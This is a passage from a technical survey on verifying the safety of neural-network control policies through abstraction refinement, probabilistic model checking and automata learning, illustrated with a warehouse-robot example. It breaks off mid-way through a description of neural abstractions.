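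Hermanns and colleagues use interpolation instead of adding every weakest precondition along the path. An interpolant is a condition that follows from the first part of a spurious path and contradicts the rest. In their toy program, a counter i starts at 0, and N is a limit greater than 2. The abstraction initially records only whether i = 0, whether i < N and whether the state is bad. Its most probable unsafe path has probability 0.81, but the counter reaches N in two steps on that path, which is impossible. Interpolation yields the predicate i < N − 1, and adding it is enough to prove that the probability of reaching a bad state is at most 0.3.

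Refining the aisle example produces a model as large as the original, but refinement is worthwhile if much of the system never needs splitting. For one version of a wireless network protocol, PRISM needed 12.6 million states and 302 seconds, while the tool built by Hermanns and colleagues needed 34,000 abstract states and 88 seconds, including all rounds of refinement. For a file-transfer protocol where almost every detail mattered, the abstract model was eventually about as large as the concrete one, and PRISM was faster.

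### Two real paths that no run can combine

A counterexample can be spurious even if each of its paths is possible. Suppose the robot starts with either a tall load or a wide one. With probability 0.08 it is sent through a low passage, where a tall load hits a beam. With probability 0.08 it is sent through a narrow passage, where a wide load hits a shelf. Otherwise, it crosses the open floor safely. If the abstraction ignores the load, the adversary can make the robot crash in both passages:

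```
start -> low passage    -> crash    0.08    possible only with a tall load
start -> narrow passage -> crash    0.08    possible only with a wide load
```

The total is 0.16, which violates the bound of 0.1. But the robot never starts with both loads, so its crash probability is 0.08 whichever load it has. The total would be right only if one starting state allowed both paths.

For each path, Hermanns and colleagues compute the condition a starting state must meet and weight it by the path's probability. They then look for a starting state that maximizes the total weight of the conditions it meets. This is a MaxSMT problem, an SMT problem in which the solver satisfies as much as it can instead of everything. In the example, the conditions "tall" and "wide" exclude each other, so the maximum is 0.08.

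The collected paths may not be all the unsafe paths that the adversary allows. Let M be the maximum from MaxSMT and U the probability of the unsafe paths not yet collected. There are three cases:

```
M > p          the violation is real
M + U ≤ p      the counterexample is spurious
otherwise      undecided, so collect more paths
```

For example, if M is 0.07 and U is 0.05, the real crash probability under this adversary could be between 0.07 and 0.12. Collecting more paths shrinks U, which usually shows whether the real probability exceeds the bound, unless the two are extremely close.

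Splitting the starting states can remove a spurious counterexample. Recording whether the load is tall gives two abstract starting states, each with a crash probability of 0.08, so the robot is safe. Hermanns and colleagues use a heuristic to choose the predicate for the split, and warn that one refinement step may not remove the counterexample.

### When the network rules out a path

A path can also be spurious because the neural policy would choose a different action at some step, even if the environment allows every step. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann addressed this case for systems without probabilities in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2023). Unlike the 2022 version, their method finds the predicates for policy predicate abstraction automatically.

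The method first ignores the network and checks whether the environment allows the path. If it does, the solver returns one concrete run, and the method runs the network on each state of that run. If the network always picks the required action, the violation is real. Otherwise, the network picks a different action in some state s. The abstract model contains that step only because the network picks the required action in another state w, which has the same abstract state and which the solver already found when it built the model. Vinzent and colleagues separate s from w, which they call witness splitting.

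Suppose the path requires the robot to drive on in an aisle, and the network selects this action only if the battery charge b is at most 4. In the concrete run, the robot arrives with a charge of 7, so it waits. If the witness has a charge of 2, the method adds the predicate b > 2. Charges of 3 and 4 are still in the same abstract state as 7, so the same path may reappear with a new witness. If that witness has a charge of 4, the method adds b > 4, which exactly separates the charges at which the robot drives on from those at which it waits. The method also propagates each new predicate backwards along the path using weakest preconditions. When several variables differ between s and w, the method adds a predicate for each of them.

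A decision boundary usually depends on many variables at once, so approximating it with limits on single variables can take many rounds. Vinzent and colleagues leave more precise predicates to future work. They also tried separating s from every other state, which was quicker on some easy problems but solved three fewer problems overall.

With a limit of 12 hours per problem, witness splitting proved 14 of 27 policies safe and found 6 unsafe. The other 7 runs timed out. Completed runs took from about a second to almost 12 hours. The general-purpose model checker nuXmv proved none of the policies safe, although it found violations sooner in some of the unsafe ones. Much of witness splitting's success came from a simple search heuristic that first explores the abstract states that agree with the unsafe condition on the most predicates. Without it, the method solved seven fewer problems. The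 method's practical limit was around 80 predicates.

### Four sources of spuriousness

*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) combines this method with probabilistic CEGAR. The network chooses one action per state, and the action's outcome is random. If an action has several possible outcome distributions, an adversary picks one. The verifier checks whether the crash probability exceeds p for some adversary and some starting state.

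The algorithm starts with a single predicate, which says whether a state is unsafe. In each round, it finds the abstract adversary and starting state with the highest crash probability. If this is at most p, the policy is safe. Otherwise, the algorithm analyses the counterexample:

```
collect unsafe paths under the adversary, most probable first
    if the environment rules out a path: split, next round
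when their total probability exceeds p, run MaxSMT
    if the best starting state gives at most p:
        collect more paths if that could help, otherwise split, next round
keep only the paths that the best starting state allows
    if the network rules out one of them: split, next round
    if the network can't follow all of them from one start: split, next round
report "unsafe"
```

A counterexample can thus fail in four ways:

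| What is wrong | Cause | Check | What the new predicates separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A path is impossible | Environment | Solver query without the network | States that do and don't meet the conditions along the path |
| A path is impossible | Network | Solver query with the network | A state where the network takes the required action from one where it doesn't |
| No start allows enough paths | Environment | MaxSMT without the network | The best starting state from starts of the paths it excludes |
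| No start allows all selected paths | Network | Solver query with the network | Starting states of the different paths |

The merged aisle is an example of the first row, the low battery of the second, and the two loads of the third. For the fourth, suppose the robot crashes in either passage only if it drives fast, whatever its load. The network makes it drive fast through the low passage with loads under 10 kilograms, and through the narrow one with loads over 20. Each path is possible under this network, and the environment allows both from any start, so MaxSMT returns 0.16. But no single load makes the robot drive fast in both passages, so the crash probability is never more than 0.08.

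To split the starting states, the algorithm takes one possible start for each path. For each variable v, it sorts the values in these states and adds the predicate "v ≤ c" for every value c except the largest. If the two starts have loads of 6 and 25 kilograms, the new predicate is "load ≤ 6". Loads of 7 to 9 kilograms are still merged with those above 20, so the algorithm needs at least one more round.

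The order of the checks saves time because queries that include the network take much longer than those without it. Vinzent and colleagues also simplify the last check. An exact answer would require a MaxSMT solver that can handle neural networks, and there is little support for such solvers. So they check only whether a single start works for all the paths in one set, chosen without regard to the network. If no start does, a different set might still prove a real violation. In that case, the algorithm splits states unnecessarily and finds the violation in a later round.

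### Why the algorithm stops with the right answer

There can be infinitely many unsafe paths, so the analysis of a counterexample needs a stopping rule. Once the total probability of the collected paths exceeds p, the algorithm adds more only while every collected path has a probability of at least 0.00001. At most 100,000 separate paths can meet that threshold. If the analysis is still inconclusive when the algorithm stops adding paths, it splits the starting states anyway.

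The overall loop eventually produces an answer because every refinement separates at least two concrete states that were previously merged, and the variables are bounded integers, so there are only finitely many states to separate. In the worst case, every abstract state contains a single concrete state. The model is then exact, but as large as the one the abstraction was meant to avoid.

A "safe" verdict is correct because the abstract model never underestimates the crash probability. An "unsafe" verdict is correct because the last check produces a real starting state from which the network can follow all the selected paths, and the total probability of these paths is above p. Both verdicts apply to the network itself rather than an extracted controller, so they depend only on the assumptions behind policy predicate abstraction. Engineers can replay the runs behind an "unsafe" verdict to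 find out what went wrong.

A second version of the algorithm computes bounds on the crash probability without needing a value for p. It starts with p = 0 and moves p up or down in steps of 0.05, keeping all the predicates it has found. The highest total probability from a real set of paths is the lower bound, and the abstract model's worst-case crash probability is the upper bound. The algorithm stops when the bounds are at most 0.05 apart. If it runs out of time first, the current bounds are still valid.

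### Results on neural policies

The experiments use planning tasks from the earlier papers, changed so that chance can cause an accident. Blocks sometimes drop onto the table, where too many of them count as unsafe. Tiles in the 8-puzzle sometimes slide into a forbidden position, and a truck with more than one package may lose one. The networks have two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. Each run had 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory. Some networks come with an applicability filter, which prevents them from choosing actions that are impossible in the current state. A selection of the results:

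| Task | Neurons per layer | Filter | Failure probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 16 | no | 0.37 to 0.41 | 18 seconds |
| 4 blocks | 64 | no | 0.17 to 0.19 | 2.1 hours |
| 4 blocks | 32 | yes | 0.19 to 1 | limit reached |
| 6 blocks | 32 | no | 0.27 to 0.30 | 4.0 hours |
| 8 blocks | 32 | no | 0.95 to 1 | 8.7 hours |
| 8-puzzle | 64 | yes | 0.95 to 1 | 2.7 hours |
| Transport | 32 | no | 0.1 to 1 | limit reached |

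All the policies in this table except the transport ones ignore the cost of moves. The algorithm completed its analysis for 16 of 32 combinations of task and network. In five of the other cases, it narrowed the interval for the failure probability to a width of less than 0.3. For all four transport policies and six of the puzzle policies, the final interval was 0.1 to 1. This still proves that the policy violates any bound below 0.1, but the policy could fail anywhere from one time in ten to every time.

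None of these networks comes close to an acceptable level of safety. In 10 of the 16 completed analyses, the failure probability is at least 0.95, and the lowest upper bound in the study is 0.19. These figures are worst cases over all starting states, so a typical run may be safer. Still, the experiments don't show whether the method can prove that a good policy fails less than once in a thousand runs. A safe policy leaves fewer real violations to analyse, which might make the proof easier, but the abstraction would have to be precise enough to rule out nearly all the spurious ones.

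Searching for the exact failure probability can be slower than checking a single bound. For one four-block policy with a failure probability between 0.27 and 0.28, proving that this probability is at most 0.5 took 399 seconds directly and 1,145 seconds as part of the search. But for another, which has an applicability filter, the direct check of the same bound ran out of time, while the search proved it in 2,056 seconds, apparently helped by predicates found for other bounds.

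Vinzent and colleagues also gave the tasks to five general probabilistic model checkers, including PRISM and Storm. These tools can't take a network as input, so the model had to encode every neuron. Storm solved one task, which had six blocks and the smallest network, and the other tools solved none. Storm took 180 seconds on that task, while the new algorithm took less than 80. COOL-MC would avoid this encoding by calling the network directly, but these tasks have too many states to list.

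### What limits scaling

Building the abstract model took about as long with probabilities as without, since an action usually has only a few random outcomes. Analysing the counterexamples is often harder, and took more than half of the running time in six cases, five of which hit the time limit.

One reason is the number of paths. In eight cases, the algorithm had to collect more than 10,000 paths just to reach the probability bound, so a stricter stopping rule would not have helped. Hermanns and colleagues never needed more than 604 in their protocol studies. Long random runs make large numbers of paths hard to avoid. If each of 20 steps has two equally probable outcomes, every path has a probability of about one in a million, and it takes more than 100,000 paths to exceed a bound of 0.1.

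Han and colleagues describe a more compact way to write such a set. Suppose a robot crashes with probability 0.01 on each round through a warehouse and otherwise starts another round. Exceeding a bound of 0.5 takes 69 separate paths, one for each possible number of rounds. A regular expression can cover them all as "any number of safe rounds, then a crash", with a total probability of 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1. Vinzent and colleagues suggest trying compact path sets in future work, but a solver would then have to check a loop with an unknown number of repetitions, which Hermanns and colleagues avoided by using finite paths.

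Applicability filters make the problem worse. With a filter, 9 of 13 analyses hit the limit, compared with 7 of 19 without one. But filtered policies are more realistic, because they can't count as safe merely by getting stuck on an impossible action.

On the transport tasks, the bottleneck is building and solving the abstract model, since analyzing counterexamples took at most 21% of the time. The model can double in size with each new predicate, and the number of solver queries grows with it. More memory and time would help with somewhat larger tasks but would not change this growth.

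Predicates can also be a poor fit. For example, a loop may force the refinement to add i ≤ 1, then i ≤ 2, then i ≤ 3 and so on. *Probabilistic Abstractions with Arbitrary Domains* extends refinement to other kinds of abstraction. It uses widening operators, which can generalise from a few iterations of a loop to a condition that holds in all of them. The method applies to probabilistic programs and doesn't cover neural networks.

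### Refinement with two players

Another approach does without path sets altogether. Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2010), in *A Game-based Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*, split the adversary into two players. Player 1 decides which concrete state the system is in, which is open only because the abstraction merged several states. Player 2 makes the choices that were already open in the original MDP. Keeping them separate gives a lower and an upper bound for both the smallest and the largest crash probability:

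```
smallest crash probability:  lower bound   both players minimise
                             upper bound   player 1 maximises, player 2 minimises
largest crash probability:   lower bound   player 1 minimises, player 2 maximises
                             upper bound   both players maximise
```

Suppose the robot can either drive on or wait in the cluttered aisle. With the aisles merged, player 1 picks the aisle and player 2 chooses whether to drive or wait. For the smallest crash probability, both bounds are 0, because player 2 can always wait if player 1 picks the cluttered aisle. This proves, without splitting the merged aisles, that a robot that makes the right choice never crashes. For the largest crash probability, the bounds are 0 and 0.5, and the true value is 0.05. An ordinary abstraction with a single adversary would give only the interval from 0 to 0.5 for both probabilities.

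The gap between the bounds also guides the refinement. A gap of 0.5 means the abstraction is too coarse to bound the largest crash probability tightly. Player 1 has to pick the clear aisle to reach the lower bound and the cluttered one to reach the upper bound, so the refinement should separate the clear-aisle states from the cluttered-aisle states. Kattenbelt and colleagues prove that a finer partition never loosens any of the bounds. The system is safe if the upper bound for the largest crash probability is at most p and unsafe if the lower bound is above p, and neither verdict requires a list of paths.

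The bounds can be tight even when the abstraction is very small. For a protocol that assigns network addresses, Kattenbelt and colleagues reduced a model of 838,905 states to 881. The longest expected time to complete the protocol was 8.225 seconds, and the small model gave bounds of 8.123 and 8.305. They chose how to group the states by hand, and their prototype built the full model before reducing it, so the reduction didn't save memory. Later work combined the games with predicate abstraction, which builds the small model directly.

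For a neural policy, player 2 is useful only if the environment still has nondeterministic choices after the network picks an action. If everything else is random, player 2 has nothing to decide, and minimising and maximising over the single adversary of an ordinary abstraction gives the same two bounds. Even then, using the gap between the bounds to guide refinement would avoid collecting 10,000 paths. However, a lower bound from the game doesn't come with concrete runs that engineers can replay.

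There is little evidence so far on how well this works with neural networks. Vinzent and colleagues included Storm's refinement engine, which uses a variant of game-based abstraction, in their comparison, and it solved none of the 32 tasks. The encoding may be the reason, because the engine had to treat every neuron as part of the model. A fairer test would combine the games with a solver built for neural networks.

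## What can refinement do when the abstraction was learned?

Counterexample-guided refinement starts from a counterexample, so it can only correct a model that makes the system look more dangerous than it is. That is enough for a derived abstraction, which leaves out no behaviour and whose only errors are false alarms. A learned abstraction can also leave out unsafe behaviour. If the warehouse robot can crash but the modeller never sees it happen, the resulting model passes the check and the loop stops in the first round, because nothing in the model shows that a crash is missing.

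Wrong probabilities are just as hard to correct. A learned chain that underestimates the crash probability may pass the check. If the chain overestimates the probability, replaying a crashing path on the robot shows that the crash is possible, but not how often it happens. Splitting states doesn't fix a bad estimate either, because improving the estimate takes more data. Most methods for refining learned models therefore deal with yes-or-no questions about single runs.

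### Learning first and checking later

*Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2022) studies recurrent networks that accept or reject strings. The safety property is a finite automaton A that accepts exactly the strings the network is allowed to accept. A network R is correct when L(R) ⊆ L(A), where L(R) and L(A) are the sets of strings that R and A accept.

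The obvious procedure is to learn an automaton H from the network and let a model checker test whether L(H) ⊆ L(A). Khmelnitsky and colleagues point out that a counterexample may be spurious, because H can accept a string that the network rejects, and that a verdict of "satisfied" is only as reliable as H's approximation of the network. Running the network on the string exposes a spurious counterexample, but a false "satisfied" is harder to catch because it comes with no string to test.

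One example is the robot whose memory of a red lamp fades. Its inputs are r (the red lamp), t (a step of waiting) and c (the signal that someone has cleared the way). The network sets its memory h to 1 at r, reduces it by 10% at each t and sets it to 0 at c. It accepts a history, meaning that the robot drives, if h is at most 0.5. The property forbids driving after r until c arrives.

The query-learning algorithm L* begins with short strings. The network accepts the empty history, "t", "c" and "rc", and rejects "r" and "rt". A two-state automaton fits all of these answers. It waits after r and drives again after c. It is identical to the property, so the check passes. But the network accepts r followed by seven t's, so the robot drives into the cluttered aisle.

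### Checking the property during learning

Khmelnitsky and colleagues combine learning and checking in one loop, which they first presented in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020):

```
repeat:
    get the next automaton H from L*
    if H accepts a string w that the property forbids:
        run the network on w
        if the network accepts w, report "counterexample w"
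        otherwise give w to L* as a correction
    otherwise:
        draw random strings and run the network on them
        if the network accepts one that H rejects, give it to L* as a correction
        otherwise report "satisfied"
```

A reported counterexample is always real, because the network has accepted it. The random strings provide a statistical guarantee for "satisfied". Any string on which the network violates the property lies outside L(A). Since L(H) ⊆ L(A), it also lies outside L(H), so it is a string that the network accepts and H rejects. Therefore

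Pr(network violates the property) ≤ Pr(network accepts, H rejects)

and the sampling test bounds the right-hand side. With log(2/γ) / (2ε²) random strings, the violation probability is below ε with confidence 1 − γ.

For ε = γ = 0.01, this formula requires about 26,500 strings. A single test would need only about 460 strings without a disagreement. The extra strings are useful because L* may propose many automata, and each test is another chance to accept a wrong one.

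In the lamp example, suppose the three letters are equally likely and a string has a 10% chance of ending at each point. The network wrongly accepts strings that end in r followed by at least seven t's, about one string in 10,700. The test has a 92% chance of drawing at least one such string. From it, L* can build an automaton with eight states, one of which represents the robot having already waited six steps. The model checker then finds r followed by seven t's, and running the network on this string confirms the violation.

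If the memory lasted 20 steps instead of seven, only one random string in 67 billion would show the error. The test would almost certainly report "satisfied", and the stated guarantee would be true, since the violation probability is far below 1%. But that probability is for random strings, and the robot may often have to wait more than 20 steps after a red lamp. The guarantee is relevant only if the test draws its strings from the histories that the robot actually meets.

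The automaton can also turn one counterexample into many. If part of the string goes around a loop in H, repeating that part gives further candidates to run on the network. Here the loop consists of extra t's, and all the longer strings are violations too. An engineer can then see that the robot forgets the lamp after any long wait, which a single string would not show.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues found in their experiments that the loop had advantages over both random sampling alone and extraction followed by a separate check. They also used it to test whether small changes to a string alter the network's output. The loop may never end, because a recurrent network can accept a language that no finite automaton describes, and L* may then keep adding states.

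*On the fly Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks through Automata Learning* describes a variant that learns the set of violations directly. For each string, the learner checks whether the network accepts it and the property forbids it. If the learned set is nonempty, the network is guaranteed to violate the property, and the algorithm returns strings that do. If the set is empty, the violation probability has a proven upper bound, but this result still depends on which strings the learner samples. The property doesn't have to be a finite automaton, since the learner only has to check whether a given string satisfies it.

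### Refining the hidden-state regions

Random strings often miss rare errors. Weiss and colleagues compare the automaton from L* with a model built from regions of hidden states. This comparison can reveal behaviour missing from the learned automaton even when that automaton satisfies the safety property.

The search starts with all hidden states in a single region and follows both models in parallel. A conflict arises when two strings lead to the same region but to different states of the automaton. The automaton has no redundant states, so some continuation must make it accept one string and reject the other. The method appends this continuation to both strings and runs the network on them, which shows whether to correct the automaton or split the region. To split a region, it trains a small classifier, a support vector machine, to separate the hidden states. Each such split adds only one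 region.

On balanced parentheses, this search reached a nesting depth of eight for both networks tested. In the same 400 seconds, random sampling reached a depth of only two for one network and three for the other. Random sampling misses nearly all balanced strings because they are so rare, whereas each correction from the directed search let L* learn one more level of nesting.

The two models can still agree and both be wrong, because the search explores only one hidden state per region to save time. In the lamp example, the first split separates h = 0 from h = 1 at about 0.5. From h = 1, one waiting step leads to 0.9, which is in the same region, so the search goes no further. It never reaches 0.48, and it accepts the faulty two-state automaton.

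Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that their method can stop too early, so they make the first split much finer than later ones. It cuts the hidden space along about ten dimensions, but the lamp network has only one hidden dimension. In 36 of 54 experiments with random languages, the search ended with exactly the language the network was trained on. It once accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

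### More memory or more training

When an extracted controller fails its check, either the extraction or the network may be at fault. Carr and colleagues use the model checker's results to decide. The model checker computes the probability of success from every combination of memory node and environment state, which shows where the controller performs badly. For these critical combinations, they measure how undecided the controller is, using the entropy of its action probabilities:

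H(μ) = − Σ μ(a) · log μ(a), summed over all actions a

The base of the logarithm is the number of actions, so the entropy ranges from 0, if the controller always picks the same action, to 1, if all actions are equally likely. If the average entropy is above a threshold, the network is probably choosing almost at random in situations that were rare in its training, so it gets more training. If the average is below the threshold, the network probably chooses suitable actions but the controller has too few nodes to reproduce them, so the controller gets more memory.

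Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, apply this test to their five-state example. The one-node controller that always goes up has an entropy of 0, below the threshold of 0.5, so the method adds a second node.

High entropy can also have a cause that more training won't remove. In the same example, three of the states look alike, and the right first move is up in two of them and down in the third. A network that learns this perfectly goes up with probability 0.67. Its entropy is 0.92, so under the test, it would be trained further, although more data of the same kind would give the same probabilities.

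For retraining, Carr and colleagues first compute a good policy for an agent that sees the true state. They run it from the critical states and train the network to predict its actions from the observations alone. This focuses training on the situations that caused the failure. But an agent that sees the true state has no reason to gather information, so the network gets no examples of doing so. In the warehouse, such an agent would never make a detour to look at a lamp.

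An earlier version of the loop by Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, improved the choices at critical states by linear programming and retrained the network on the result. People had to design the memory by hand, for instance with a rule that the controller changes nodes when an observation repeats. Extracting the memory from the network worked much better on larger tasks:

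| Task | States | Cost, memory designed by hand | Cost, extracted memory | Cost, best conventional solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 11 | 4.31 | 4.33 | 4.30 |
| Medium maze | 23 | 14.40 | 13.29 | 12.04 |
| Large maze | 38 | 100.21 | 23.02 | out of memory |
| 25×25 grid | 625 | 531.05 | 35.32 | out of memory |

The costs are expected values, and lower is better. Extraction took about ten times as long on the large grid, at 6,514 seconds compared with 622.

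This loop also reacts only when the controller fails. In the lamp example, the extracted controller passes, so the loop stops at once without detecting the network's fading memory.

*Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (Boetius and Leue, 2024) proposes repairing the network itself. A counterexample here is a starting state from which the network reaches an unsafe state. Simulating whole runs after every small change to the weights would take a lot of computation, so a second network, the safety critic, is trained to predict how close each run will come to an unsafe state. The algorithm adjusts the first network until the critic rates all known counterexamples as safe, and corrects the critic whenever it wrongly rates a counterexample as safe.

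If the repair ends, the policy is safe, provided that the search finds a counterexample whenever one exists. Otherwise, the repair can end by wrongly declaring the policy safe, as can refinement of a learned model. The repair may also never end. Boetius and Leue assume an environment without randomness and have not yet tested the algorithm.

### Training on abstract states

Engineers can avoid the mismatch between a network and its finite model by training the network on the model's own states. *Learning on Abstract Domains* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) divides the state space into boxes before training and gives the network only the lower and upper bounds of the box that contains the current state. In a task where a car has to climb out of a valley, the network might receive bounds of 0 and 0.2 for position and 0 and 0.02 for velocity. Every state in a box produces the same input, so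 the network takes the same action in all of them. As with Bak and Tran's rounded inputs for ACAS Xu, a proof holds only as long as the controller keeps replacing each state with its box.

Building the model takes one call to the network per box. The method computes the range of positions and velocities the car can reach when it takes the network's action from anywhere in the box, then adds a transition to every box that overlaps this range. For example, if the next position is between 0.11 and 0.39 and the next velocity is between 0.015 and 0.025, the range overlaps four boxes. The size of the network hardly matters because the method, unlike MOSAIC, doesn't have to search for regions where the network's action is constant. Jin and colleagues prove that the model covers every real transition.

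They tested the method on four control tasks, with these results when there was no disturbance:

| Task | Property | Abstract states | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | angle stays within 90 degrees | 1,100 | proved | 2 seconds |
| Pendulum | at a negative angle, it eventually stops turning in the negative direction | 1,100 | not proved | 2 seconds |
| Car in a valley | reaches the goal | 1.3 million | proved | 19 minutes |
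| Cart with a pole | cart and pole stay within their limits | 10 million | no violation found | 4.1 hours |
| Four cars in a row | no collisions | 10 million | no violation found | 6.0 hours |

The last two analyses stopped at a preset limit of 10 million states. Jin and colleagues describe these properties as partially verified, but the unexplored states could still contain a violation. They attribute the failed pendulum property to the over-approximation of the next states, so the failure may be a false alarm. The proofs also cover only small sets of starting states. The car, for example, starts at rest within 0.0001 of a single position.

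Verification takes less computation with large boxes, but the policy can be worse because it has less information. For the car and the cart, smaller boxes led to higher rewards. With the finest boxes, all four policies eventually did about as well as networks trained in the usual way.

Trainify, a later tool, finds the box sizes by refinement. It starts with large boxes, trains the network and checks the properties. If a check fails, it halves the boxes where the violation occurs, but only along the dimensions that appear in the property, and continues training. It doesn't test whether a counterexample is spurious. An unnecessary split requires another round of training and checking, but it also gives the policy more information.

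In the warehouse, a policy whose input shows only that the robot is in an aisle has to choose the same action in both aisles. If the robot drives on, it could crash, so the check fails. After the split distinguishes the two aisles, training can produce a policy that drives through the clear aisle and waits in the cluttered one. Ordinary refinement improves only the model of a fixed policy, whereas this split also lets the policy improve.

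Trainify's developers used it on six control tasks and proved all the properties they had chosen. Simulation found no violations. For networks trained in the usual way, the verification tool Verisig 2.0 proved the properties in 8 of 16 cases. This comparison favours Trainify, because Verisig doesn't support some of the properties, but simulation found violations of three of the properties Verisig had not proved. In ten comparisons of reward, the policies trained with Trainify did better in four, equally well in four and worse in two.

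Retraining can also undo earlier progress, because changing the policy in one box may change its behavior elsewhere. Trainify therefore has to check all the properties again after each round. The procedure does not guarantee that training will eventually find a policy that satisfies them all.

Training on boxes removes the uncertainty about what the network does, but the proof still depends on the equations of motion. Both methods assume that engineers know these equations and that each action has a single outcome. Jin and colleagues can allow for disturbances up to a fixed size by enlarging the range of next states, but the proof doesn't cover larger ones. For the pendulum, the angle property still held when the angular velocity could be off by 0.1, although the model grew to about 10,000 states. Neither method computes crash probabilities, though Trainify suggests adding them for networks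 that choose actions at random.

The range of next states must also be correct. Trainify computes it with a general numerical optimiser, which can stop at a local maximum and return too small a range. The model would then omit a real transition. This is unlikely for small boxes and smooth motion, but ruling it out requires an optimiser with guaranteed bounds.

If engineers learn the equations of motion from data, errors in this environment model can again lead to a false "safe" result. For example, if the car never skidded during data collection, the learned equations don't include skidding, so the model checker finds no counterexample with a skid, however small the boxes are.

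## How wrong can a learned abstraction be, and what can close the gap?

A skid missing from the data is one of four errors that can make a learned model look safer than the real system. Each has a counterpart in the warehouse:

| Error | Example | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|
| Controller and network choose different actions | After a red lamp, the extracted controller waits as long as necessary, but the network forgets the lamp after seven steps | Reveals the disagreement once a long wait occurs |
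| Merged states behave differently | One abstract state stands for both aisles | None, if the data don't tell the aisles apart |
| The samples miss a rare transition | The robot crosses 20 times without a crash | Helps, but slowly |
| Conditions change after sampling | The cluttered aisle becomes more common | Helps only if the data come from the new conditions |

### Small disagreements over many steps

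Suppose an extracted controller and its network choose different actions in a fraction ε of all steps. To compare their crash probabilities, imagine running both from the same start with the same random outcomes. The two runs are identical until the first disagreement. If one run crashes and the other doesn't, there must have been a disagreement at some step. The probability of at least one disagreement in H steps is at most the sum of the probabilities for the individual steps, which is H · ε. Therefore

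|Pr(network crashes within H steps) − Pr(controller crashes within H steps)| ≤ H · ε

If the policies are stochastic, the total variation distance between their action probabilities replaces the disagreement rate. Errors in learned transition probabilities add up in the same way, which is why the bisimulation bounds grow as γ approaches 1.

At a disagreement rate of 1% over 100 steps, the bound is 1, so it guarantees nothing. The decision trees that Farooq and Iqbal extracted for their drones disagree with the networks in 2.1% of cases, so the bound for a 200-step flight is 4.2.

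The bound can be exact, although it looks pessimistic because most disagreements are harmless. Suppose the robot passes a staircase once in every 100-step run, and the controller brakes there but the network doesn't. If they agree everywhere else, they agree on 99% of steps, yet only the network crashes, and it does so in every run. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) describes a similar case in Frozen Lake, a task in which an agent crosses a grid with holes in the ice. A learned policy can match the expert in every state except one and still fall into a hole because of its action in that state. The paper therefore recommends judging a policy by simulated runs rather than by its accuracy.

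A bound of 0.01 on the difference over 100 steps requires a disagreement rate of at most one in 10,000. One could also test whole runs, and about 300 runs without a disagreement would show, with 95% confidence, that at most 1% of runs contain one. But an engineer who can run the network 300 times can count its crashes without extracting a controller.

### What merging hides

Even unlimited data can give a wrong model. If both aisles are logged only as "aisle", a chain fitted to the log averages them and moves from "aisle" to "crash" with probability 0.05. This is correct only while the robot enters the cluttered aisle one time in ten. If the layout changes and the robot enters it with probability 0.6, the true crash probability is 0.3, but the chain still gives 0.05. It also gives 0.05 for a robot already in the cluttered aisle, where the true probability is 0.5.

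Time limits cause errors even when the start and the conditions stay the same. Suppose the robot now stays in the cluttered aisle for another step with probability 0.5 and crashes otherwise. In 1,000 crossings, it spends 900 steps in the clear aisle. It enters the cluttered aisle 100 times and stays for two steps on average, for a total of 200. Of these 1,100 steps, 900 lead to the goal, 100 lead to a crash, and 100 lead back to "aisle". The chain therefore moves from "aisle" to "crash" with probability 100/1,100, or about 0.09.

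| Event | True probability | Fitted chain |
|---|---|---|
| Crash at any time | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Crash within two steps | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Still in an aisle after three steps | 0.025 | 0.008 |

The first row is right because a run can enter the crash state only once, so the probability of eventually crashing equals the average number of moves into that state per run, and fitting preserves such averages. The other two rows depend on timing. The chain combines the quick aisle with the slow, cluttered one, so it does not record that a robot still in an aisle after two steps must be in the cluttered one.

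The estimate of 0.09 is cautious, but a small change to the example makes the chain underestimate the risk. Suppose the robot stays in the clear aisle with probability 0.5 at each step, and the cluttered aisle behaves as before. In 1,000 crossings, the robot now spends 1,800 steps in the clear aisle and 100 in the cluttered one, and it crashes 50 times. The chain gives a probability of 50/1,900, or 0.026, for a crash within two steps, while the true value is 0.05. The chain would therefore satisfy a bound of 0.03 even though the robot violates it.

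Sometimes the log contains enough information to find the mistake. In the example with the slow cluttered aisle, a robot that has already spent one step in an aisle is much more likely to crash than one that has just entered, so a statistical test like Alergia's would separate the two histories. In the original example, no test on the log can help, because the robot's history is the same before either aisle and it leaves after a single step. Only a person or a sensor that can tell the aisles apart can correct the model.

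### Transitions that nobody has seen

A finite sample cannot prove that an event is impossible. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a coin tossed forever. The probability of eventually getting heads is 1 if heads has any chance on each toss, and 0 otherwise. If only tails have come up so far, both values are still possible, no matter how many tosses there have been.

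Engineers can rule out transitions they have never observed in two settings. In the "grey-box" setting, they know which transitions are possible and estimate only their probabilities. In the "black-box" setting, they don't know which transitions are possible, but assume that each possible one has at least some minimum probability. If the minimum is 0.01, they can rule out a transition with 95% confidence after visiting its starting state about 300 times without seeing it. If the minimum is 0.0001, they need about 30,000 visits.

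Someone has to justify that minimum. For a die or a communication protocol, the design may provide one. For a robot on a warehouse floor, there is hardly ever a reason why a dangerous skid should have a probability of at least 0.01. With a time limit, the assumption is unnecessary, because a missing transition with probability at most u per step changes the result by at most H · u. But 300 visits per state only give u = 0.01, and over 100 steps the bound is again 1.

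### Proving the error bound after training

Proof can close part of the gap even when the model comes from training. Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, study systems with known equations of motion that are hard to analyse directly. The equations have the form ẋ = f(x), where f gives the direction and speed of change in each state x. A small neural network N learns to imitate f in a loop:

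```
1. train N on sampled states
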